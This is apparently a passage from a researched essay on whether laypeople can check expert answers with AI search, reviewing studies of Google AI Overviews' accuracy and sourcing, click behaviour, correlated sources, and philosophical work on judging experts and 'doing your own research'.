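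Oumi also tested whether the links supported the summaries. In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) reports that one AI model compared each answer with the answer key and another compared every claim with the passages the summary linked to. Of 1,609 summaries, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong.

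This test is strict because a summary with the right answer failed if it added one unsupported detail. Oumi also compared claims only with the linked passages, so support elsewhere on the same page may not have counted.

The summaries seem to have become less well supported as they became more accurate. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both versions, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of summaries that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The Miami Herald article says that 37% of correct answers lacked full support in October and 56% did in February, but those are shares of all 158 answers. The shares of correct answers that lacked full support are about 42% and 60%.

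Google's spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3 points of their usual result on a version of the test that Google corrected. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about errors, but it doesn't address whether the questions resemble real searches. The Decoder explains that SimpleQA's writers kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so error rates on it should be higher than on ordinary searches.

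Oumi estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on 5 trillion searches a year. But *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (The Deep View, 2026) points out that not every search brings up a summary. If 18% do, as in a month of American browsing data from 2025, and 9% of those summaries are wrong, the figure is about 9 million an hour. It would be lower still if ordinary questions are easier.

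AI search tools have done far worse on other tasks. Fortune (2025) reports a Columbia University test in which eight tools had to identify news articles from excerpts and together answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly.

### Tests with trending searches and health questions

Xu and colleagues used searches that people were actually making, which partly answers Google's objection, although half of the searches were about sport. They split 7,491 summaries into 98,020 individual claims and had a language model compare each with the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%. Another 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, and the pages conflicted on the remaining 1.4%.

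The 11.0% figure for claims without clear support is probably too high. The researchers couldn't read cited pages on social media, and if those pages supported every claim they could have, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between the search and the check, so some accurate claims no longer matched their sources.

Results were much worse for health questions of the kind people ask chatbots. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test, in September 2026. Physicians wrote a marking scheme for each question, with points awarded for what a good answer includes and deducted for specific mistakes. An answer might lose 8 points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and in a separate check it agreed with physicians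 slightly more closely than they agreed with one another.

Summaries appeared for 96% of the questions and earned 38% of the available points. They lost points mostly by leaving things out, scoring 54% for accuracy and 22% for completeness. For 2,065 of the summaries, physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of these summaries made such a claim. One claim to avoid was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The summaries did much better at recognising emergencies, advising care with appropriate urgency in 95% of 413 such cases.

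| Test | Questions | Text supported by its sources | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, described by Webb | Difficult short factual questions | 67% of claims | 91% of answers right |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | 89% of claims | Not tested |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | 57% of cited statements | 54% of accuracy points |

The 57% estimate has a wide margin of error (45% to 69%) and leaves out factual statements with no citation, which made up another 21% of the text. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims about health, but they had only 74 health summaries, and trending searches tend to be short. They also counted each fact separately. If a sentence contains three facts and the source confirms two, they count two successes and one failure, while a test of whole sentences may count only the failure.

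Agnoli and colleagues recommend hiding or ignoring the summaries until they improve. But they didn't score the ordinary search results with the physicians' scheme, so their scores don't show that a patient would learn more by skipping the summary. The scheme also suits longer answers. The typical question had 31 words, far more than most people type into Google, though results were similar for the shorter questions.

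Well-supported summaries were no more accurate than poorly supported ones, and summaries without citations scored about as well as those with them. A lay reader therefore can't treat a row of links as a sign that the medical advice is sound. The comparison was between whole summaries, so an unsupported sentence might still be more likely to be false than a supported one in the same summary.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, tested 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. When Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet (a passage copied from one website), the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. Only 11% of the AI summaries contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor.

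In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI summaries about liver blood tests gave normal ranges without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so a patient with a worrying result could have concluded that it was normal. Google then removed the summaries for those searches, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. Google replied that many of the Guardian's examples came from "incomplete screenshots" and that the summaries linked to reputable sources, according to Travel Tomorrow. Those links do not show that the summaries were accurate, since a reputable source may not contain what the summary attributes to it.

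Courts have also begun to hold Google responsible. Bonk (2026) reports one such ruling from June in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. It is hard to establish how much harm the errors do. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record of it exists outside the company that gave it.

### What people click

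Few people open the links on search pages with AI summaries. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults, with their consent. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on only 1% of visits. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after seeing a page with a summary than after seeing one without (26% against 16%).

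Summaries appear more often for some kinds of search, which could explain part of the difference in clicks, though the difference remained after adjusting for the length and form of the search and for people's individual habits. Pew's data also contain some error, because its team collected the results pages in April and Google may have shown people different pages in March. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that gives firmer evidence. Summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% in the experiment, compared with a 47% fall in Pew's figures, and did not make people more satisfied.

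People who leave a results page without clicking may have found their answer there, which search companies call "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to a search engine's ranking after which a click-based measure got worse while estimated good abandonment improved. But people also leave satisfied when they believe a summary that is wrong.

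People describe themselves as more careful with AI summaries than they appear in click data. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, an interview study, about a third of participants commented on the summaries. Most of those who read them were sceptical, and nobody reported ending a search at a summary. Interviewees may take more care than usual when they know a researcher is listening, or they may remember their most careful searches.

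### Whether AI search improves people's answers

The case for summaries is strongest for people who would not otherwise read the sources carefully. Even when there was no summary, Pew's participants clicked on a result in only 15% of visits. Someone who would otherwise skim a few headlines may well do better with a paragraph that answers the question. Overruling a summary is also risky, because a reader has to be very good at spotting errors to be more accurate than a summary that is right 91% of the time.

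In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, Simmich (2025) reports a small randomised trial with 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, none of whom had worked in a health profession. They answered questions using either Microsoft Copilot, which searches the web and writes an answer, or Google in a private window, which was meant to keep AI Overviews from appearing.

Participants completed eight tasks about finding and paying for care. In one scenario, Hamid, a wheelchair user in a rural town, can't afford the taxis he needs to look for work. Participants had to list what would determine whether he could get a government mobility allowance, and find a phone number for someone who struggles with English.

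Average accuracy was 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google. Copilot users did clearly better on two of the eight tasks. They listed 4.7 of the six eligibility criteria, compared with 3.4 for Google users, and 84% of them named the right service for arranging aged care, compared with 58%. Google users did better at finding the phone number (79% against 64%) and a nearby mental health centre (69% against 53%), but with so few people these differences could be due to chance. The pattern is at least plausible, because a summary can gather criteria from a long page, whereas a phone number with any error is useless and the safest place to get it is the agency's own site.

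The scoring favoured Copilot because participants lost no points for adding wrong information. Copilot users typically gave answers more than twice as long, perhaps because they pasted in the tool's text. A Google user who named one correct service would score lower than a Copilot user who named two correct services and three wrong ones.

The trial used a free version of Copilot from late 2024, and paid tools available at the time did substantially better when the researchers tested them alone. Copilot had scored 58.2% when the researchers pasted in the questions, ten points below the people using it. Participants may have scored higher because they asked better questions or opened the sources, or because Copilot improved in the two months between the tests.

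Another trial, *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of false summaries by asking 261 people whether a medical treatment works, for example whether traction helps lower back pain. One group saw only ordinary search results. A second also saw an AI summary that the researchers had instructed a model to get wrong, and a third had both the false summary and a chatbot that coached them in checking sources without giving the answer. People engaged with the chatbot, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy, partly because chatting took time away from reading results. The experiment tested how well people resist false summaries, not how they are affected by ordinary ones, which are usually right.

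People using a chatbot can also miss what else is available. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), people looked for live events in a catalogue of several thousand. Those using a chatbot searched too narrowly because they couldn't see the range of events, and they often picked one of the first suggestions. Choosing a concert needs no expertise, but a patient who doesn't know which treatments exist has the same difficulty.

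### When sources copy one another

Comparing several sources helps only if one can be wrong when the others are right. Suppose a lay judge checks a chatbot's yes-or-no answer against an AI summary and a web page, and each of the three is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of questions and all three wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. They will therefore agree on 52% of questions and be right on 0.512 / 0.520 = 98.5% of those.

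If the chatbot and the summary both took their answer from the web page, the three will always agree but will be right only 80% of the time. In between, two of them may share an origin while the third is independent:

| Sources | How often all three agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 52% | 98.5% |
| Two share an origin, one is independent | 68% | 94.1% |
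| All share an origin | 100% | 80% |

In every row, the reader sees three sources giving the same answer. Copying makes this agreement both more common and less informative. All three sources give the same wrong answer on 0.8% of questions when they are independent and on 20% when they are copies, which is 25 times as often.

Disagreement between sources alerts people to a mistake. A Miami Herald article describes how Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to Google's AI summary, there were no credible reports of his death. Punwasi could tell something was wrong because a newspaper headline about the death appeared just below the summary.

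The sources cited in an AI summary overlap a good deal with the results below it. Xu and colleagues found that on average 70% of the websites cited in a summary also appeared on the first page of results. In Agnoli and colleagues' health searches, the summary cited 44% of the top five results. Someone who scrolls down to check a summary will therefore often open a page that it already cites. Reading that page can still reveal that the summary misstated it, but it doesn't provide independent evidence that the page is right.

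Two AI systems may draw on the same source material even if they cite different pages, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text. Someone who checks a Gemini answer with a Google search may be comparing one Gemini answer with another. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that summaries may rely more on what Gemini learned in training than on the pages they cite, which would explain why citation support and accuracy were unrelated. But retrieval must make some difference. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time when used on its own, and the company says AI Overviews are more accurate because they search first.

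### Pages written by AI

A language model may also have written the pages that a summary draws on. Hu and colleagues note that Healthline, a health site that earlier research rated highly, has published AI-generated articles. Agnoli and colleagues report that AI Overviews cite certain commercial publishers, including Healthline, more heavily than ordinary results do. Readers have no easy way to tell whether the cited articles were AI-written. If one was, the summary, the article and the chatbot answer the reader is checking could all repeat an error that began in a model.

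Measuring how common such pages are requires software that detects AI writing, and a detector that often mistakes human writing for AI will exaggerate the share. One way to check is to run the detector on text from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, when hardly anyone published AI-written articles. Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education used on new Wikipedia articles, passed this test. But its figure of 5.8% covers only articles by newcomers whom Wiki Education had trained, so the share on the rest of the web could be very different. AI writing is also harder to detect when a person has edited it.

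AI-written Wikipedia articles matter for search because Wikipedia is the second most cited site in AI Overviews, after YouTube, in Xu and colleagues' data. If an AI Overview repeats an unsupported sentence from one of these articles and links to it, a reader who follows the link will find that the article agrees with the summary. Only readers who open the source the article cites will discover the problem, and few do.

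Summaries could also reduce the supply of pages written by people. At least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite carry advertising, and their publishers earn nothing from a reader who stops at the summary. Xu and colleagues warn that publishers may respond by producing less original work, which would leave later summaries with poorer sources. Their study didn't measure whether this is happening.

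AI search doesn't necessarily send everyone to the same few sources. The five most cited websites account for 20% of the citations in AI Overviews, whereas the five most common sites account for 47% of ordinary first-page links. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analysed an experiment with 37,561 Washington Post readers, some of whom saw an AI answer above the newspaper's own search results. It reports that the AI answers spread readers' collective attention across a wider range of articles. Those articles all came from one newspaper, however, and a wider range of websites protects a lay judge only if their writers researched the question independently.

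## Which expert questions can be settled by looking things up

Independent sources protect a lay judge against false statements, but an expert answer also takes skill. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), describes an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A lay judge can find many of the same facts with a search engine but gains little of the skill to apply them.

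### Five kinds of step

It helps to sort the steps in an expert answer into five kinds:

- stating a fact, such as a dose or a deadline
- choosing which facts matter to the question
- applying a rule or description to the particular case
- drawing an inference from several facts, where each conclusion depends on the one before
- making a judgment from experience

Two invented examples show how expert questions differ. In the first, an older woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin has a twisted, swollen knee, and her daughter asks whether her mother can take ibuprofen. In the second, a couple in England bought a newly built house from its builder eight years ago. A wall is cracking, and they ask whether it is too late to sue.

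| Kind of step | The knee | The house | Lookup-checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | A claim for breach of an ordinary contract expires after six years | Yes |
| Choice of fact | Realising that the warfarin matters, not just the maximum dose of ibuprofen | Realising that the Defective Premises Act 1972 allows a separate claim, with a 30-year limit for homes finished before 28 June 2022 | Only after somebody has named the fact |
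| Application | Deciding whether the warning rules out even a single tablet for her | Deciding whether the crack makes the house unfit to live in, as the Act requires | The rule is, but not whether the case meets it |
| Multi-step inference | Switching to paracetamol, which can strengthen warfarin's effect after several days of regular use, and so arranging an extra blood test | Working out from the completion date which limit applies, and from the builder's finances whether suing is worthwhile | Each link is, but not whether a link is missing |
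| Judgment from experience | Telling a sprain from bleeding inside the joint | Predicting whether a judge would blame the builder or a neighbour's tree | No |

If the daughter searches for how much ibuprofen an adult can take, she will find the right dose and have no reason to keep looking. Her question also leaves out the most urgent possibility, that the swelling is blood. The couple may give up after reading that they had six years to sue, which is correct for a contract claim.

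Experience is hard to look up partly because much of it isn't written down. *Do Your Own Research* (Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning, 2022) cites historians and ethnographers of science who found that even highly competent researchers can't fully describe what they do.

The steps that can be checked by looking things up aren't always the same. If thousands of people have the same problem, somebody will probably publish a page that works through all five steps, and a layperson can look up the finished answer. There is no such page for an unusual combination of circumstances. Finding a missing fact can also help someone with training get the later steps right, as it seems to have done for Imperial College's medical students.

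### A five-step model

An invented example shows how much the steps that searching doesn't improve can matter. Suppose an answer needs five correct steps, and a layperson has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Searching raises that chance to 90% for three steps and leaves it at 50% for the other two. An expert gets each step right 95% of the time.

layperson before search = 0.5⁵ = 3.1%

layperson after search = 0.9³ × 0.5² = 18.2%

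expert = 0.95⁵ = 77.4%

share of the gap closed = (18.2 − 3.1) / (77.4 − 3.1) = 20%

Searching makes the layperson nearly six times as likely to reach the right final answer but closes only a fifth of the gap to the expert. It looks much more useful on single steps, where it raises the layperson's average accuracy from 50% to 74% and closes 53% of the gap to the expert's 95%. This is another reason a quiz on separate facts can understate the gap to experts.

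The result depends heavily on how many of the steps a search can help with:

| Steps raised to 90% | Whole answer right | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 3% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 9% |
| 3 | 18.2% | 20% |
| 4 | 32.8% | 40% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 75% |

Even if a better search engine made the three lookup steps certain to succeed, the layperson would still be right only 25% of the time.

The steps usually aren't independent, but their probabilities can still be multiplied if the 50% and 90% are each the chance of getting a step right when all the earlier ones are right. Choosing the wrong statute may ruin every later step, but the answer is already wrong by then, so this dependence doesn't affect the result.

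Differences between questions matter more. Suppose half the questions are familiar to the layperson, who gets each step right 80% of the time on those and 20% of the time on the rest. The average per step is still 50%, but the layperson now gets (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) / 2, or 16%, of whole answers right before searching. If searching raises accuracy on three of the steps to 90% for every question, success rises to 25% and searching closes 14% of the gap. If it raises accuracy on those steps to 98% for familiar questions and 82% for unfamiliar ones, success rises to 31% and searching closes 24% of the gap.

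In the extreme case, the layperson starts with all five steps right or all five wrong. Correcting three steps then doesn't help, because a layperson who started with wrong steps still has the other two wrong.

The share therefore depends on how the errors cluster, though the layperson stays well behind the expert in every version. The model is also too strict in one respect, because people sometimes reach the right answer by a wrong method, especially on multiple-choice questions. Its 20% is close to the 22.5% estimated for GPQA, but the inputs are invented, so the match is not evidence that the model is correct.

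### Answers that are hard to find but easy to confirm

Some questions take hours to answer but only minutes to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but which anyone can check quickly once it is completed. Wei is interested in training AI through reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell good outputs from bad ones.

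OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025), the set of hard search questions described earlier, is another of Wei's examples. Finding an answer takes searching about 100 websites, according to Wei's announcement of the essay, reposted by OKX. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) notes that BrowseComp's creators made sure that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could solve the questions.

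A question in this style might ask for a novelist who trained as a vet, lost an election in 1974 and named a boat after a grandmother. No single search is likely to find this person, but someone who already has a name can easily check it against a biography, because the question lists everything the answer must satisfy and each condition is a stated fact. A second novelist could also fit, though enough unusual conditions make that unlikely.

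Expert questions seldom come with a list of possible answers. A non-expert could confirm that a sprain explains a twisted, painful, swollen knee, but bleeding into the joint explains it too. To reject a wrong diagnosis of a sprain, they would have to know there was another diagnosis to consider.

For other tasks, checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers. Getting a second opinion on a knee is similar, because another doctor has to examine it.

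A supplied answer helps lay judges most when it replaces a choice they would have to make with a statement they can check. If a chatbot tells the couple about the Defective Premises Act, they can look up the Act and its time limit. In the five-step model, this would raise a fourth step to 90% and double the share of the gap closed, from 20% to 40%. But if the chatbot tells them they are too late because the limit for contract claims is six years, they can confirm the limit and will find nothing to suggest the conclusion is wrong. Lay judges can therefore catch a false statement more easily than an omission.

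*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives three examples of AI output that takes relatively little effort to check. People can run a program, put a proof through a proof assistant such as Lean, and click a link to see whether it is real. These checks are useful but narrow. A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, as Wiki Education often found. Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but someone who knows the field still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

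Wei also gives the example of Instagram, which took engineers years to write but can quickly be checked to see that it works. An ordinary user can see at a glance that photos load, but not whether the company stores passwords safely. To confirm that nothing is wrong, the user would need to know what faults to look for.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that this problem is common even in shopping. Its author expects that deep research into a randomly chosen product would usually reveal flaws that the buyer hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Companies then have little reason to fix them. The essay attributes to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, the view that such cases are rare. The disagreement matters for scalable oversight, which depends on lay judges noticing flaws. However, the shopping argument is based on the author's general impression of products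 and doesn't measure how often buyers miss something important.

### Judging the expert instead of the argument

Someone who can't check an argument can still try to judge the person making it. Goldman's paper is about how a novice can do this when two apparent experts disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman accepts that novices usually can't assess an expert's reasons, but argues that they can have their own grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than the other's.

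Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by "meta-experts", including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, reviews the same five kinds of evidence and is much more pessimistic. A browser makes all five easier to find, but not always easier to interpret.

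Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if a novice can't determine whether it is true, and "exoteric" if a novice can. Experts' arguments are full of esoteric statements, so Goldman suggests watching how the experts handle each other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. These exchanges are easy to find with a browser, but the expert who replied last may just have had more time. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth replies can come from skill at debating. Levy expects well-prepared debaters, including those paid by an industry, to outperform genuine experts unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Chatbots weaken this evidence further because they can write a fluent reply to almost any objection.

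Agreement among experts, like agreement among web pages, means less when they share a source. Goldman shows with probabilities how much a second expert adds. Suppose expert X supports a claim and expert Y agrees. Starting from even odds, the odds that the claim is true become:

(chance that X supports it if true / chance that X supports it if false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if it is true / chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

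If X is right 80% of the time, the first fraction is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so X's support alone makes the claim 80% likely. An equally reliable and fully independent Y multiplies the odds by another 4, which raises the probability to 16/17, or 94%. If Y agrees with X 90% of the time whether or not X is right, the second fraction is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and Y adds nothing. If Y agrees 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, the probability is 6/7, or 86%.

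Anyone can look up a scientist's citation counts on Google Scholar, but the counts don't show how independently the citing researchers reached their views. Levy adds that good scientists constantly depend on one another for data, methods and a sense of which ideas are dead ends. An outsider who finds them deferring to each other can't easily tell healthy trust from groupthink. Dissenters can also blame their low citation counts on gatekeeping.

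Credentials are easier to check. A patient can look up a surgeon's registration and specialty, which is enough to expose an impostor. Checking credentials doesn't help when both sides are well qualified. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the campaign to cast doubt on climate science.

Non-experts can often find financial interests by searching online, since journals and charities commonly disclose their funding. Goldman cites a 1999 review of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may also choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, which could explain some of the difference. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to see. Levy points out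 that ordinary scientists also have careers and grants to protect, so each side in a dispute can accuse the other of having an interest in the outcome.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge (esoteric) can become one that anyone can check (exoteric). In 2001 an ordinary person couldn't tell whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true must know something, and it is reasonable to extend some trust to the people that astronomer trains. Similarly, a driver can tell that a repaired car works. But Levy notes that a driver whose new brake pads work well can tell only that the mechanic fitted them properly, not whether the old ones needed replacing.

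Published track records must be read carefully for the same reason. A surgeon with poor results may be taking the hardest cases. Test scores give AI models unusually detailed track records, but, as with Google's AI summaries, a model's record on one kind of question may not predict how well it answers another.

Levy concludes that people use Goldman's evidence mainly to extend trust they already have. A professorship, for example, will impress only someone who already trusts universities. To settle an ongoing dispute with this evidence, a novice would have to judge things such as how much scientists in that field should rely on one another, which takes expertise. Levy compares this with "epistemic trespassing", in which an expert in one field judges questions in another.

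This is convincing for long-running public disputes, but those are a selected sample. Levy acknowledges that disputes tend to end when a quick look at credentials or funding can settle them, so the ones that persist are those that such evidence can't settle. GPQA's questions were selected in a similar way. Choosing between a registered surgeon and a person selling supplements on social media is much easier.

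### The debate on "doing your own research"

Some people prefer not to rely on experts at all. Your Local Epidemiologist's *How should we respond to people "doing their own research?"* says that some people take the phrase as a call for due diligence, and others as the mistaken belief that a web or chatbot search can replace years of training.

Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning treat doing your own research as a way to answer questions without depending on other people's answers. They argue that, strictly speaking, nobody can do this, just as nobody drives on a highway they built alone. Researchers depend on "scaffolding", meaning the teaching, tools, feedback and colleagues that turn a beginner into a competent investigator. Without it, people may stop searching too early, look for support for what they already think, or misjudge what they find.

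Beginners may also fail to notice that they are doing badly. In a 2018 experiment by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, participants diagnosed imaginary patients from symptoms that were informative but not conclusive. They were cautious at first, but after a few cases their confidence rose far above their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this the "beginner's bubble".

More research doesn't always correct a non-expert's mistake. In the nineteenth century, Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. Amateurs have since spent decades on "solutions" and on trying to persuade mathematicians that Wantzel was wrong. Because the problem is easy to understand, people can underestimate how much mathematics it takes to see why it has no solution.

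Ballantyne and colleagues recommend "humble inquiry" rather than asking people to stop researching. This means asking whether one is competent to answer a question before trying, and then learning more, proceeding carefully or deferring to an expert. But beginners are often bad judges of their own competence, and Ballantyne and colleagues accept that humble inquiry also requires people to be reasonably good at judging their competence.

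Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, argues that on topics with an expert consensus, laypeople who want the truth do better to defer to the experts. Levy still allows "shallow research", such as reading Wikipedia or a historian's popular book to find out whom to believe. "Deep research", in which a layperson weighs the original evidence, is much riskier. Levy recommends doing it mainly to understand the subject, as pupils do with physics experiments at school. If a pupil's spring doesn't seem to obey Hooke's law, the pupil should suspect a mistake in the experiment before doubting the law.

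Levy doubts that anyone can quantify how much more weight the experts' view deserves, beyond saying that it deserves a lot more. The deference threshold gives a rough idea. For a consensus that is right 95% of the time, the required ratio is 19 to 1.

Non-experts can defer to a consensus only where one exists and covers the question. Experts agree that taking ibuprofen with warfarin is risky, but there is no consensus on what is wrong with one particular woman's knee. A tenant who can't afford a solicitor has no expert to defer to, and has to do the research or go without an answer.

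In *Playing the Expert*, Joshua Blanchard (2023) raises a different doubt about how independent lay research is. When two laypeople argue about the origins of COVID-19, each tends to memorise and repeat the arguments of favoured experts, which Blanchard calls "epistemic cosplay". They are still deferring to experts, though ones they have picked themselves.

The best counterexamples to Levy's argument come from patients. Levy mentions AIDS activists who learned the language of virology so that researchers would listen to them. In a draft reply, *Doing Your Own (Patient Activist) Research*, McKenna argues that they did more than understand existing science. Drawing on Steven Epstein's history of the movement, McKenna describes how activists in the 1980s and 1990s challenged the design of drug trials. Desperate patients were lying about their health to get into trials, or obtaining the drug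 elsewhere when they learned they were on a placebo. The activists knew this because they knew the participants, and they argued that this behavior made the results less reliable than they looked.

These activists had no medical credentials, but they worked in organised groups rather than alone with a browser. McKenna calls such groups "research collectives", with their own training, rules of discussion and division of labour. They had set up much of the support that Ballantyne and colleagues consider necessary. Some of the activists later worked with the scientists they had criticised.
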